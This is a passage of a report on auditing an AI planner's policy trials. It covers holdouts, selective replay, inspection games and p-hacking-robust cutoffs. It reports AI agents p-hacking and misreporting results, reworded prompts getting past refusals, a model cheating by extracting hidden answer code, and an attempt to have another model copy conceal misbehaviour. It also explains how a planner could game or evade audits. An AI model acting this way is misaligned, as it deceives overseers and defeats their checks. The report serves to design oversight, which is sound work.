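In the first two rows, 40 useless policies and 40 policies worth 8 points in total lead to claims that differ by only 1.2 points, about two standard errors of the claimed total. The adopted results alone are therefore a poor basis for the correction, and the auditor should use all 200 trials, including the failures.

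Online companies need such a correction for their own planning. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), from Airbnb, addresses how to estimate the bias in the total effect of features tested in online experiments. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, warns that companies that add up the estimates for launched features can significantly overstate what a product group achieved and give it too many resources.

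Amazon's remedy pulls each estimate towards the average of all true effects. If true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a trial has standard error s, the corrected estimate is

(σ² × estimate + s² × μ) / (σ² + s²)

With μ = 0 and both σ and s equal to 0.2, this halves every claim, so 20 points become 10. If every policy has a true effect of exactly 0.2, σ is zero and the corrected total is 8. *Overcoming the winner's curse* shows that the corrected total is unbiased even after selection, as long as μ and σ are right. Gaming would distort μ and σ somewhat. Reporting the best of eight analyses in 20 of the 200 trials would raise the average by about 0.03 points, which adds at most about 1 point to the corrected total, but hiding many failures would distort the total more.

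First-hand evidence of how far the effects measured in company-wide holdouts fall short of the summed claims would be more useful than these formulas. Eppo, which sells software for running experiments, writes that the cumulative effect often fails to match the sum of the individual wins, partly because of the winner's curse. That fits the arithmetic, but a vendor's general remark is weak evidence about the size of the shortfall.

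After the correction, a holdout of this size can reliably detect only severe gaming. If eight of the 40 policies came from gamed trials and do nothing, the true total falls from 8 to 6.4 points, and the auditor has a 13% chance of detecting the shortfall in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chance rises to 38% if half the policies do nothing and 85% if none of the 40 works. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall from eight ineffective policies, the auditor would need to hold out about 5,000 people.

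### What else breaks the sum

The total can also differ from the corrected sum because the policies affect each other. The phone calls and a weekly lunch club may both reduce loneliness, but a resident who already gets the calls may gain less from the lunches. If each policy loses a quarter of its effect when the others are in place, 8 points become 6. Policies such as free bus travel and the lunch club may also strengthen each other.

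Effects can also fade. The trials measured ratings after three months, while the holdout covers a year. If half of each gain has disappeared by then, the auditor will find a gain of 4 points even though every claim about the first three months was accurate. Measuring both groups at three months and again at a year would show how much of the shortfall appeared later.

Spillovers can shift the result either way. A resident who gets the calls may become more sociable and cheer up a neighbour in the holdout, which narrows the gap. If the city moves volunteers from the holdout group to the served group, the holdout becomes worse off and the gap widens.

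Withholding the policies from whole districts reduces contact between the groups, but residents of the same district tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between residents' totals within a district is 0.02 and the auditor surveys 100 people per district, the auditor needs about three times as many people to get the same precision as withholding the policies from individuals.

A planner whose reward depends on the gap in ratings between served residents and the holdout group has a reason to neglect the holdout group. Suppose its 40 policies achieve nothing, but it cuts the holdout group's ordinary home visits and the group's ratings fall by 8 points in total. The auditor then sees the same gap that an honest planner with working policies would produce. Coaching the served residents to give higher ratings would also produce a false gap.

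To distinguish these cases, the auditor can track each group's ratings from before the policies began. If the served group rose by 8 points, the policies may have helped. If it stayed level and the holdout fell, neglect is a more likely explanation. A recession could lower ratings in both groups, so following similar residents in another city also helps.

### Protecting the holdout and the people in it

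The auditor should choose the holdout group by lottery. Before the first policy begins, the auditor should publish the lottery's outcome, the measurement dates and the method of correcting for the winner's curse. Someone other than the planner should run the group's ordinary services, with a budget that doesn't depend on the result. The auditor can check spending records and make unannounced visits to see whether the group still gets everything it got before. Survey interviewers should not know who belongs to which group.

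As with repeated trials, the planner ideally shouldn't know either. A separate office could hold the list and deliver the policies, though staff would probably work out some of the names. If the holdout shows a shortfall that the correction doesn't explain, the auditor can choose some policies for new trials to find out which failed.

Holdouts leave people without policies that the city believes will help them. In the example, each person in the holdout goes without an average of 0.2 points on each of 40 ratings. That may be acceptable for lunch clubs and reminder letters, but not for heating aid in winter or anything residents have a legal right to. The auditor should exclude such policies from the holdout and the sum, and check them in other ways. Holding out 225 people to learn whether the portfolio achieves anything is much easier to justify than holding out 5,000 to detect eight gamed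 policies.

If a city can train only enough volunteers to reach a fifth of residents each quarter, it can decide the order by lottery and compare residents already served with those still waiting. Nobody waits longer than the shortage requires, but the comparison ends when the last group is served, so it may not show whether the effects fade later.

When the city does hold people out, it should follow the safeguards for repeated trials by getting independent ethical review and offering those people the policies afterwards. It should also tell residents how the lottery works and limit each person's time in the holdout group to about a year. The ethics committee should be able to end the holdout early if the policies help a great deal. The committee would check the results several times and a chance difference could mislead it, so it should set a stricter threshold for stopping early than for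 the final comparison.

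## Running an AI analyst again to see whether it selects results

A holdout audit measures what a planner's policies achieve, but it doesn't show how the planner chose which results to report. To find that out, the auditor needs to know what the planner would have reported if the data had been different. A human researcher can't reliably say, because nobody can forget ratings they have already seen. But an auditor can reset an AI analyst to its state before it saw the data, give it altered data and record what it chooses to report, hundreds of times if necessary.

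### Whether AI agents select results

Gunsilius and colleagues asked four AI agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 54%. The data covered an employment programme with nine outcomes, each measured twice. Eighteen independent tests would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so Luna and Sol probably searched through subgroups and statistical models as well. Luna also reported significance 97% of the time with data from three published studies in which the treatment was fake.

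Similar behaviour occurs in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse randomised tests of product changes. In "a number of sessions" (the paper gives no count), the agent recommended p-hacking, for example, removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users encouraged it. One asked whether there were valid reasons to drop a date whose removal would make the result significant.

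Agents can refuse a direct request to p-hack, but Daley and colleagues report that a reworded request can get past the refusal. They cite a working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026).

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Telling the agents about a researcher's prior beliefs made little difference to their estimates or conclusions. Explicitly asking for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's conclusions, without a comparable change in its estimates, but had little effect on Codex.

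Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then read the agents' logs and code. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 collaborators had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion.

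That definition is narrow, and two papers are a small sample. One of the original authors thought the results clearly came from post hoc choices. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, also misreported results five times, though the main agent caught every case. But what the agents were asked to do probably matters most. These agents had a question to answer, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding. A planner that depends on good results is more likely to ask for a compelling finding too. An auditor can't assume that an agent that behaved well under one prompt will behave well under another.

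### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues therefore propose testing the agent that did the work, using the prompt it received. Their method, selective replay, measures whether the agent is more likely to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result. Suppose an AI analyst reports that the phone calls raised life satisfaction, with p = 0.02.

1. The auditor saves the analyst's prompt and code, along with a statement of the statistical model and the hypothesis it tested.
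2. The auditor draws many random subsamples of the residents and runs the saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if the code gives a p-value of 0.02 or less.
3. The auditor resets the analyst and gives it the original prompt with one of the subsamples. The analyst makes all its choices again, and the auditor records whether it picks the same analysis.
4. The auditor repeats this for other subsamples, some favourable and some not, and compares how often the analyst picks the original analysis in each group.

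The saved code usually runs in seconds, while a new analysis can take many minutes. So the auditor can use the code to sort thousands of subsamples and rerun the analyst on only a few hundred.

Each subsample contains a resident at most once, because drawing with replacement would create duplicates that an agent might notice and respond to. Gunsilius and colleagues also had to update the sample size in the data's documentation to match the subsample, because agents in early tests spent time trying to explain the difference.

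Let f be the share of favourable reruns in which the analyst picks the original analysis, and g the share of the other reruns. If the calls have no effect, an analysis fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.02 or less on 2% of datasets, so the analyst's overall chance of picking it is 0.02f + 0.98g. The selection multiplier, λ, compares the favourable rate with this overall rate. For a reported p-value p,

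λ = f / (p × f + (1 − p) × g)

and the corrected p-value is p × λ. The table applies this to four imaginary analysts that all report p = 0.02.

| How the analyst chooses | Picks it when favourable | Picks it otherwise | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the results | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Leans towards favourable results | 30% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Reports the best of eight independent analyses | 93% | 11% | 7.5 | 0.15 |
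| Almost never reports an unfavourable result | 10% | 0.3% | 20 | 0.40 |

For the best of eight tests, the correction agrees with a direct calculation. The chance that at least one of eight independent tests gives a p-value of 0.02 or less is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 0.15. The auditor gets this figure without knowing that the analyst ran eight tests. When true effects vary enough, the same search can be undetectable from the reported t-statistics, however many there are, so replay can detect gaming that no test on the t-curve could.

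### Error rates and lost power

On the simulated employment data, the median multiplier for Luna was 19. With 640 reruns per analysis, the corrected test gave false positives on 5.1% of 99 datasets, compared with 98% for Luna's own p-values. On the three real studies with fake treatments, the correction lowered the false positive rate from 97% to 5.9%. Both corrected rates are close to the intended 5%, though with 99 datasets the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

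The correction also discards some real findings. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated more trials in which the programme raised employment and reran Luna 240 times for each. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result.

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Luna's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98% | 2% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 50% |
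| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

Part of the loss arises because Luna sometimes chose an outcome that the programme didn't affect. Most of it comes from the correction, which uses the upper end of a confidence interval to allow for the limited number of reruns. A planner that fixes its analysis in advance therefore has a better chance of showing a modest effect than one that searches and then accepts a correction.

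An analysis cost Miao and colleagues $1.68. At that price, 240 reruns for one policy would cost about $400, and the auditor could check all 40 adopted policies in the running example for about $16,000. Repeating even one trial with 1,400 people would probably cost far more.

### Two published datasets

Gunsilius and colleagues then tried replay on real questions. For the first, they posed as a pro-immigration think tank and asked Luna to lead with its most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes. It chose the one with the clearest negative estimate, whether the government should be responsible for the unemployed, and reported p = 0.0123. In its log, Luna described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

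The reruns, which each used 16 of the 46 countries, did not support this. Luna picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable reruns and 32 of 500 others, which gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The result remained significant at the upper end of the confidence interval. An analyst can therefore select its results and report a finding that is still significant after correction.

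The other dataset came from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Luna reported that the increase raised employment (p = 0.025). It picked the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable reruns and 7.2% of the others, which gave a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper bound was 0.052, so the corrected test no longer rejected the hypothesis of no effect.

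The reruns also showed that Luna selected results when choosing how to measure employment, for example with or without managers, and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. It chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result. Yet two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

Both applications used subsamples containing more than a third of the data, while the proof that replay works requires that fraction to become very small as the dataset grows. The confidence intervals don't include the error from this approximation, so an upper bound of 0.052 should not be treated as very different from one of 0.048.

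### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues developed a different check, called the agentic bootstrap. Replay keeps the prompt and changes the data, whereas the agentic bootstrap keeps the data and changes the prompt. The auditor gives many AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs, logs every sound analysis they try, and finds where the reported result falls among them. The "m-value" is

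m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 1% of the logged analyses find a gain at least as large as the one the city reported, m is 0.02, and the city's choice of analysis looks unusual.

This method needs the data but not the original analyst, so an auditor can use it on a government ministry's report. Miao and colleagues applied it to analyses by human research teams who had studied immigration and welfare. Of the reported analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. If the teams had picked at random from the logged analyses, we would expect about 5% and 1%.

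An unusual result may still be the right one, for instance if most agents make the same mistake. The m-value also depends on which agents the auditor includes. Adding agents with extreme beliefs can make the same extreme report look ordinary. A low m-value doesn't show that the effect is real, because it compares analyses with each other and not with what chance would produce.

The method also relies on agents with different beliefs trying different analyses. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in their first round of ten models. The gap between their results grew over ten rounds as they tried different analyses, and widened again when each agent chose one result to report. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AI model Miao and colleagues had used. Thirteen of 18 agents told to oppose immigration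 found significant negative effects, and nine of 19 told to favour it found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

Replay and the agentic bootstrap disagreed about Luna's report on immigration. In the bootstrap, about 12% of 811 logged analyses had a t-statistic at least as negative as Luna's, giving an m-value of 0.23, so the report looked unremarkable. But replaying Luna had shown that it selected the report for its significance. Replay is more useful for an AI planner because it tests the planner's own choices. Human planners can't be reset, so the agentic bootstrap suits them better.

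### Checking numbers against run records

Replay relies on the reported p-value, so the auditor should first check that it came from the analysis the report describes. AI agents usually leave code, logs and result files that make this possible. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numbers in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a city's report might give the lunch club's gain as the gain from the phone calls.

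Searching the files for the reported number is therefore a poor test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the words around a number identify the right result, and compares the number with nearby decoys. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified (92%).

The program certified only 23% of the numbers it checked, but annotators could trace 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers in two samples. An auditor should have a person check uncertified numbers and not count them as evidence of misconduct. An AI verifier recovered more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

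Meta's agent prevents some of these errors by design. Daley and colleagues describe a reporting tool that issues a report only if every table and figure links to the output of an analysis program. But a number taken from a trial's only favourable week would pass both this check and the program built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Meta therefore also audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and extensions of running experiments.

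Counting the analyses in the log isn't enough to correct for such searches, because the right correction also depends on what the agent would have tried on other datasets. With the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses of its own and used a standard correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay raised it only to 0.053. The count ranged from 6 to 194 in the reruns, and at least a quarter of the reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

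### Where the assumptions fail

Replay assumes that the analyst selects about as strongly on a subsample as on the full data. This could fail if the analyst notices a small real effect on loneliness in a large trial but can't distinguish it from noise in a subsample. More reruns wouldn't help, because they would only estimate more precisely how strongly the analyst selects on subsamples. The phone-call trial has only 400 residents, so a tenth of it is 40 people, and an analyst that searches through subgroups in the full trial might not do so in a sample that small.

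The analyst must also choose the same analysis often enough for the auditor to compare rates. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, Luna never picked its original analysis again in 640 reruns. Gunsilius and colleagues treat the corrected p-value as 1 in such cases, so the planner can't gain from being erratic. But an honest planner with an open-ended prompt could lose a real finding this way.

Gunsilius and colleagues call another assumption "trust your agent". The analyst has to describe its analysis accurately, and then judge whether each rerun chose the same one. A planner could exploit this with a vague description. If the planner says only that it tested whether the calls improved wellbeing, an analysis of any of the eight outcomes would match. Both rates would then be 100%, so the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.02. The auditor should therefore use the code to decide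 what counts as a match, or have a different model decide, as Gunsilius and colleagues did for the restaurant data.

An analyst can describe an analysis accurately and still game the result. The method assumes that each analysis has one valid way of calculating its p-value. If the analyst tries several standard errors for the same model and reports the smallest, the auditor might record every rerun as a match and miss the search.

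The prompt must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Meta's users broke this condition when they looked at their results and then asked the agent for a more favourable week. People can also select among runs. Suppose a city runs an AI analyst eight times, the analyst picks a different outcome each time without regard to the results, and the city reports the run with the best result. Replay would give a multiplier of 1, because the city, not the analyst, did the selecting. A dated registration of the prompt and a complete record of runs kept by the model's supplier would help.

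Finally, the analyst must not recognise the rerun, or it could select results in real trials but not in reruns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the minimum-wage data, but it mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, the multiplier was 1.01, so recognition probably doesn't explain the result. The same model reported false positives on 74% of the simulated datasets, so a multiplier near 1 on one task is weak evidence about how the model will behave on another.

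A planner that also designed the experiment violates several of these conditions. It knows that it recruited 400 residents, so a dataset of 100 would look like a rerun to it. If it watched the ratings arrive, its memory already depends on the data, and resetting it to the start of the analysis wouldn't remove what it had learned. How it selects results may also change as it learns from one trial to the next.

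The planner also makes choices that the auditor can't replay with existing data. It might have added residents until the result became significant, or stopped the trial early after a good week. Subsampling the 400 residents it ended up with doesn't show what it would have done if the first 200 ratings had been different. The auditor will also miss hidden trials if it replays only the analyses that the planner reported.

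The city can avoid many of these problems by having one system design the trial and register the question, and a second system analyze the ratings. The survey firm sends the ratings to the second system, which has no memory of the design or of earlier trials. The auditor keeps a copy of the second system with its exact version, prompt and settings. If the model's supplier withdraws that version, the auditor can no longer repeat the check, so the contract should guarantee access until the audit is over.

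## How a planner that expects the audit changes what it shows

If a planner knows how an auditor will check its work, it can adapt before the check. It may stop gaming, game only where it expects no check, or switch to a kind of gaming that the auditor's tools miss. Its choice depends largely on the auditor's rules.

### When gaming pays

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. It models an inspector with limited resources who checks whether someone who would gain from breaking a rule has kept it. Avenhaus writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) that the inspector wants above all to deter violations, and to quickly detect any that still occur.

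In the simplest version, gaming a trial pays if

gain > audit probability × detection probability × penalty

Suppose gaming a trial is worth 1 to the planner, the penalty is 10, and an audit detects gaming 60% of the time. If the auditor checks every trial, the expected penalty for gaming one is 6. The expected penalty still exceeds the gain as long as the auditor checks more than one trial in six.

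Honest planners also fail audits sometimes, which weakens the deterrent. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where false alarms are unavoidable. If the audit wrongly flags 5% of honest trials, gaming raises the risk of a penalty by only 55 percentage points, and the auditor has to check 18% of trials instead of 17%.

The difference is much larger for weaker tools. If the planner reports the best of eight analyses, one repeat of the phone-call trial with 1,400 people detects the exaggeration only about 30% of the time. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would have to repeat 40% of all trials. A penalty based on reported t-statistics can't deter selection that can't be detected from those statistics, because honesty wouldn't reduce the planner's risk of being penalized.

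### Committing to a lottery

Suppose an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and catching a gamed trial raises it by 10. An auditor that decides trial by trial has no reason to audit a planner it believes is honest. The planner predicts this and will start gaming once the audits stop. The two reach an equilibrium when the auditor checks one trial in six and the planner games one in six, because at those rates neither gains by changing.

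If the auditor instead publicly commits to checking slightly more than one trial in six, whatever it believes about the planner, the planner does best by staying honest. This stops the gaming with almost the same amount of auditing. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The commitment is credible only if the auditor's budget doesn't shrink when its audits find nothing.

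The auditor should announce the audit rate and choose the trials by lottery. If the planner knows that the auditor will audit exactly 33 of 200 trials, and learns of each audit as it happens, it can safely game any trials left after the 33rd audit. Rolling a die for each trial keeps the risk at one in six until the end, but the number of audits will then vary, usually between about 23 and 44. The auditor can avoid both problems by drawing a fixed number of trials after the planner has filed all its results, as in unannounced replication.

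### What happens between scheduled checks

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long let many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, which is the same one-in-six rate but without a lottery. It publishes the dates a year ahead. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days between monitored days. Around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when the level was far below the limit.

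Zou rules out most innocent explanations. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had probably cut back briefly while the monitor was running, without making up for it later.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate the pollution cuts. When cities expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, and Zou doesn't show who cut the rest of the pollution.

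The air was actually cleaner on monitored days, so the readings could all have been accurate, and an auditor who checked the instruments would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a planner that knew which trials an auditor would repeat could run those honestly and game the others. More frequent checks seem to help. At sites that measured every third day, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of them.

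Checks can also be missed at times that suit the planner. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for air-quality monitors that shut down when local agencies expected bad air. They tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. If a planner loses a wave of survey data or cancels an auditor's visit, the auditor should ask whether the gap was likely to help the planner.

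### What a penalty means for an AI planner

A government can punish a public body by cutting its budget or dismissing its managers. An AI planner has no salary or career to lose, so the auditor has to work out whose behaviour the penalty would change.

A penalty might fall on the people who run the AI system. If the city fines the supplier, the supplier has a reason to change how it chooses, instructs and supervises the planner, whether or not the planner knows about the fine. This resembles an ordinary inspection game, with the supplier as the player being inspected.

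If the planner pursues goals over time, it might also care about losing its authority to run trials, but that penalty can be no larger than the value it places on the authority. If it values its authority at only 3 times what it gains by gaming one trial, and checks again detect 60% of gaming, the auditor has to check 56% of trials to deter it. If it values its authority at less than 1.67 times the gain, it gains more by gaming than it expects to lose, even if the auditor checks every trial. A planner that expects a copy of itself to take over may care even less about losing its authority.

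The developer could also subtract the penalty from the score used to train the planner. Training then tends to remove any behaviour that lowers the average score, even if the planner doesn't understand why. But it may remove only the gaming that audits catch. Suppose audits detect 90% of gaming in half of the trials and 30% in the other half, an average of 60%. If the auditor checks 20% of trials, gaming lowers the planner's expected score by 0.8 per trial in the first half and raises it by 0.4 in the second. Training would reward a planner that learned to distinguish the two halves and gamed only the second. To prevent this, the auditor would have to base the audit rate on the trials where gaming is hardest to detect, and check at least a third of them.

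### Critical values that allow for the response

An auditor can also make gaming less rewarding by demanding stronger results. Raising the usual cutoff of 1.96 should make false successes rarer, but the planner may respond by searching for longer. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2023) calculates a cutoff that accounts for this response.

In their model, a researcher studies an effect that doesn't exist and runs one experiment after another. She stops at the first significant result, or when she runs out of money, time or patience. Let γ be the probability that she can complete the next experiment before that happens, and S the probability that a single experiment is significant. The probability that she ends up reporting a significant result is

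S / (1 − γ(1 − S))

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of planned studies that researchers never completed. γ lies between about 73% and 91% in the social sciences and between 77% and 86% in medicine, so they use 80%. With that value and the usual cutoff, where S is 5%, the researcher reports a false success 21% of the time.

To bring the rate of false successes down to 5%, S has to fall to about 1%, a fifth of the usual level. This raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.58, or from 1.64 to 2.33 for a one-sided test. A record of the published article, *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026), gives the same one-fifth rule. Under the stricter cutoff, the researcher runs an average of 4.8 experiments instead of 4.2, but the rate of false successes stays at 5%.

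The table applies their formulas to planners that can keep searching for longer.

| Probability of completing the next try | False successes at a cutoff of 1.96 | Cutoff needed for 5% | Average tries at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 34% | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 84% | 3.5 | 95 |

The last row is probably closest to an AI planner, which can run an analysis for a dollar or two. At the usual 5% cutoff, this planner makes about 17 tries on average. If an auditor corrected for this by dividing the cutoff by 17, the planner would respond by making about 77 tries and would still report a false success 23% of the time.

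McCloskey and Michaillat prove that their cutoff still limits false successes when the tries are positively correlated, as they usually are when a researcher tests several versions of one analysis. It should also limit them for a planner that keeps searching after its first success, because the extra searching doesn't change whether the planner has a success to report. The extra searching does make the reported effect larger, and the cutoff doesn't limit that exaggeration.

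A higher cutoff also hurts honest planners. If the phone calls truly add 0.3 points, the 400-person trial has 32% power at a cutoff of 1.96, 14% at 2.58 and about 2% at 3.5. To reach 80% power, the city would need about 1,400 people at 1.96 and about 2,100 at 2.58. If the planner can search almost without limit, it is better to restrict the search by registering trials and analyses in advance. McCloskey and Michaillat suggest using their cutoff alongside pre-analysis plans, because a plan doesn't stop a researcher from repeating a whole trial and hiding the failures.

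### When the measure improves but the target does not

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Zou mentions the scandal as an example of what polluters can do when they anticipate a regulator's checks. Randomising test dates wouldn't have helped, because the software detected each test as it happened.

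An auditor who had only laboratory results would have found nothing suspicious. The emissions really were low in the laboratory, so nobody had to hide failures or search for a favourable analysis, and another laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same readings. Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

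The same could happen with the phone calls if the volunteers coach residents to give higher ratings. Repeating the trial with the same script and questionnaire would not expose the coaching, nor would a holdout group. The other tools would miss it too. The effect on the ratings is real, so the p-curve is right-skewed and the share of successes matches the trials' power. The registered outcome matches the reported one, and the analyst did nothing wrong, so replay finds no selection.

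To expose the problem, the auditor has to measure wellbeing in a way that the volunteers can't influence. For example, interviewers who know nothing about the calls could ask residents how they spent the previous day, then score their wellbeing from 0 to 10. Suppose the interviewers' scores vary as much as the residents' own ratings and correlate with them at 0.7. With 1,400 people, the difference between the two measured gains has a standard error of about 0.08 points. If the residents' own ratings rise by 0.5 points and the interviewers' scores don't rise, the difference is about six standard errors.

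A smaller difference would be harder to interpret, because the calls might make residents feel more satisfied without changing how they spend their days. The auditor can first try both measures on policies whose benefits nobody disputes, to see how closely they usually move together. If the city later rewards the planner for raising the interviewers' scores, the planner will have a reason to influence those too. The auditor should therefore have several measures available and not tell the planner which one it will use.

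### AI systems that recognise a test

AI systems can also behave differently because they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking their instructions. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But it also made models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The improvement may therefore be smaller outside tests.

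Test results also depend on how the auditor handles cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI introduced in June (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

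| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. A standard rule stops an auditor from choosing the number it likes best, but the rule covers only the cheating the auditor detects. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

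METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would be more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had this concern because Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, and because OpenAI had reported incidents to METR that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that outsiders who only test a model before release can't tell whether it has improved or learned to hide its faults, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

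### Deliberate evasion and selection

A planner can become good at passing audits without ever trying to evade them. Suppose a city tries out many AI planners and drops any that fails an audit. At the start, half are honest and 40% game their results in a way that each audit detects 60% of the time. The other 10% game theirs in a way that each audit flags only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly flags honest planners.

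After five audits, the share of surviving planners that game their results has fallen from 50% to about 17%. Almost all of those use the method that the audit can't detect, so further audits of the same kind will achieve little. If the city also prefers planners with better results, and undetected gaming makes a planner 30% more likely to be kept in each round, the share using the undetectable method is about 42% instead of 17%. These changes can happen even if no planner knows that audits exist.

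Training can have the same effect within a single system by strengthening whatever behaviour passes the audit. Deliberate evasion is different because the planner, or somebody who built it, intends to defeat the audit. In the case of Volkswagen's software, people at the company intended the evasion.

Surprise audits and penalties can work against a planner that weighs its chances of being caught, but they do little against one that would behave the same way whether or not anyone was checking. For the second kind, the auditor should reserve at least one tool that nobody uses to choose, train or reward planners. If the city starts replacing planners that the tool flags, it gradually selects for planners the tool doesn't flag, and the tool becomes less reliable, as a holdout set does with repeated use.

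To find out whether a planner responds to audits, the auditor could randomly assign each trial a 10% or 50% chance of being repeated, tell the planner which, and keep to those rates. If the planner exaggerates less where the chance is higher, it is responding to the risk, much as pollution varied with the monitoring calendar. If it exaggerates equally in both groups, selection or carelessness is more likely. A difference wouldn't prove intent, because training can also produce a planner that behaves well whenever it sees signs of an audit. The auditor would need many repeats to measure the difference precisely.

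### Whether several tools are harder to satisfy than one

The case for using several tools together rests on four premises.

1. The planner has to satisfy all of the tools at once.
2. Each tool detects some gaming that the others miss.
3. A planner that changes its behaviour to satisfy one tool doesn't thereby satisfy the others.
4. The tools fail independently, so a planner that escapes one still has the usual chance of failing the next.

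If each of five tools detects 40% of gaming and all four premises hold, the planner escapes all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

The first premise holds only if the auditor follows up every failed test. To keep false alarms at about 5% across five independent tests, the auditor would have to run each one at the 1% level, and each would then detect less gaming. The planner must also be unable to choose which trials go to which test.

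The second premise is clearly true of some tools. Checking a registry can reveal a switched outcome that leaves no trace in the t-curve, and using a new measure of wellbeing can reveal coaching that the registry check would miss. The premise is much weaker for p-curve analysis, tests for excess significance and tests on the t-curve, because they all use the same reported statistics.

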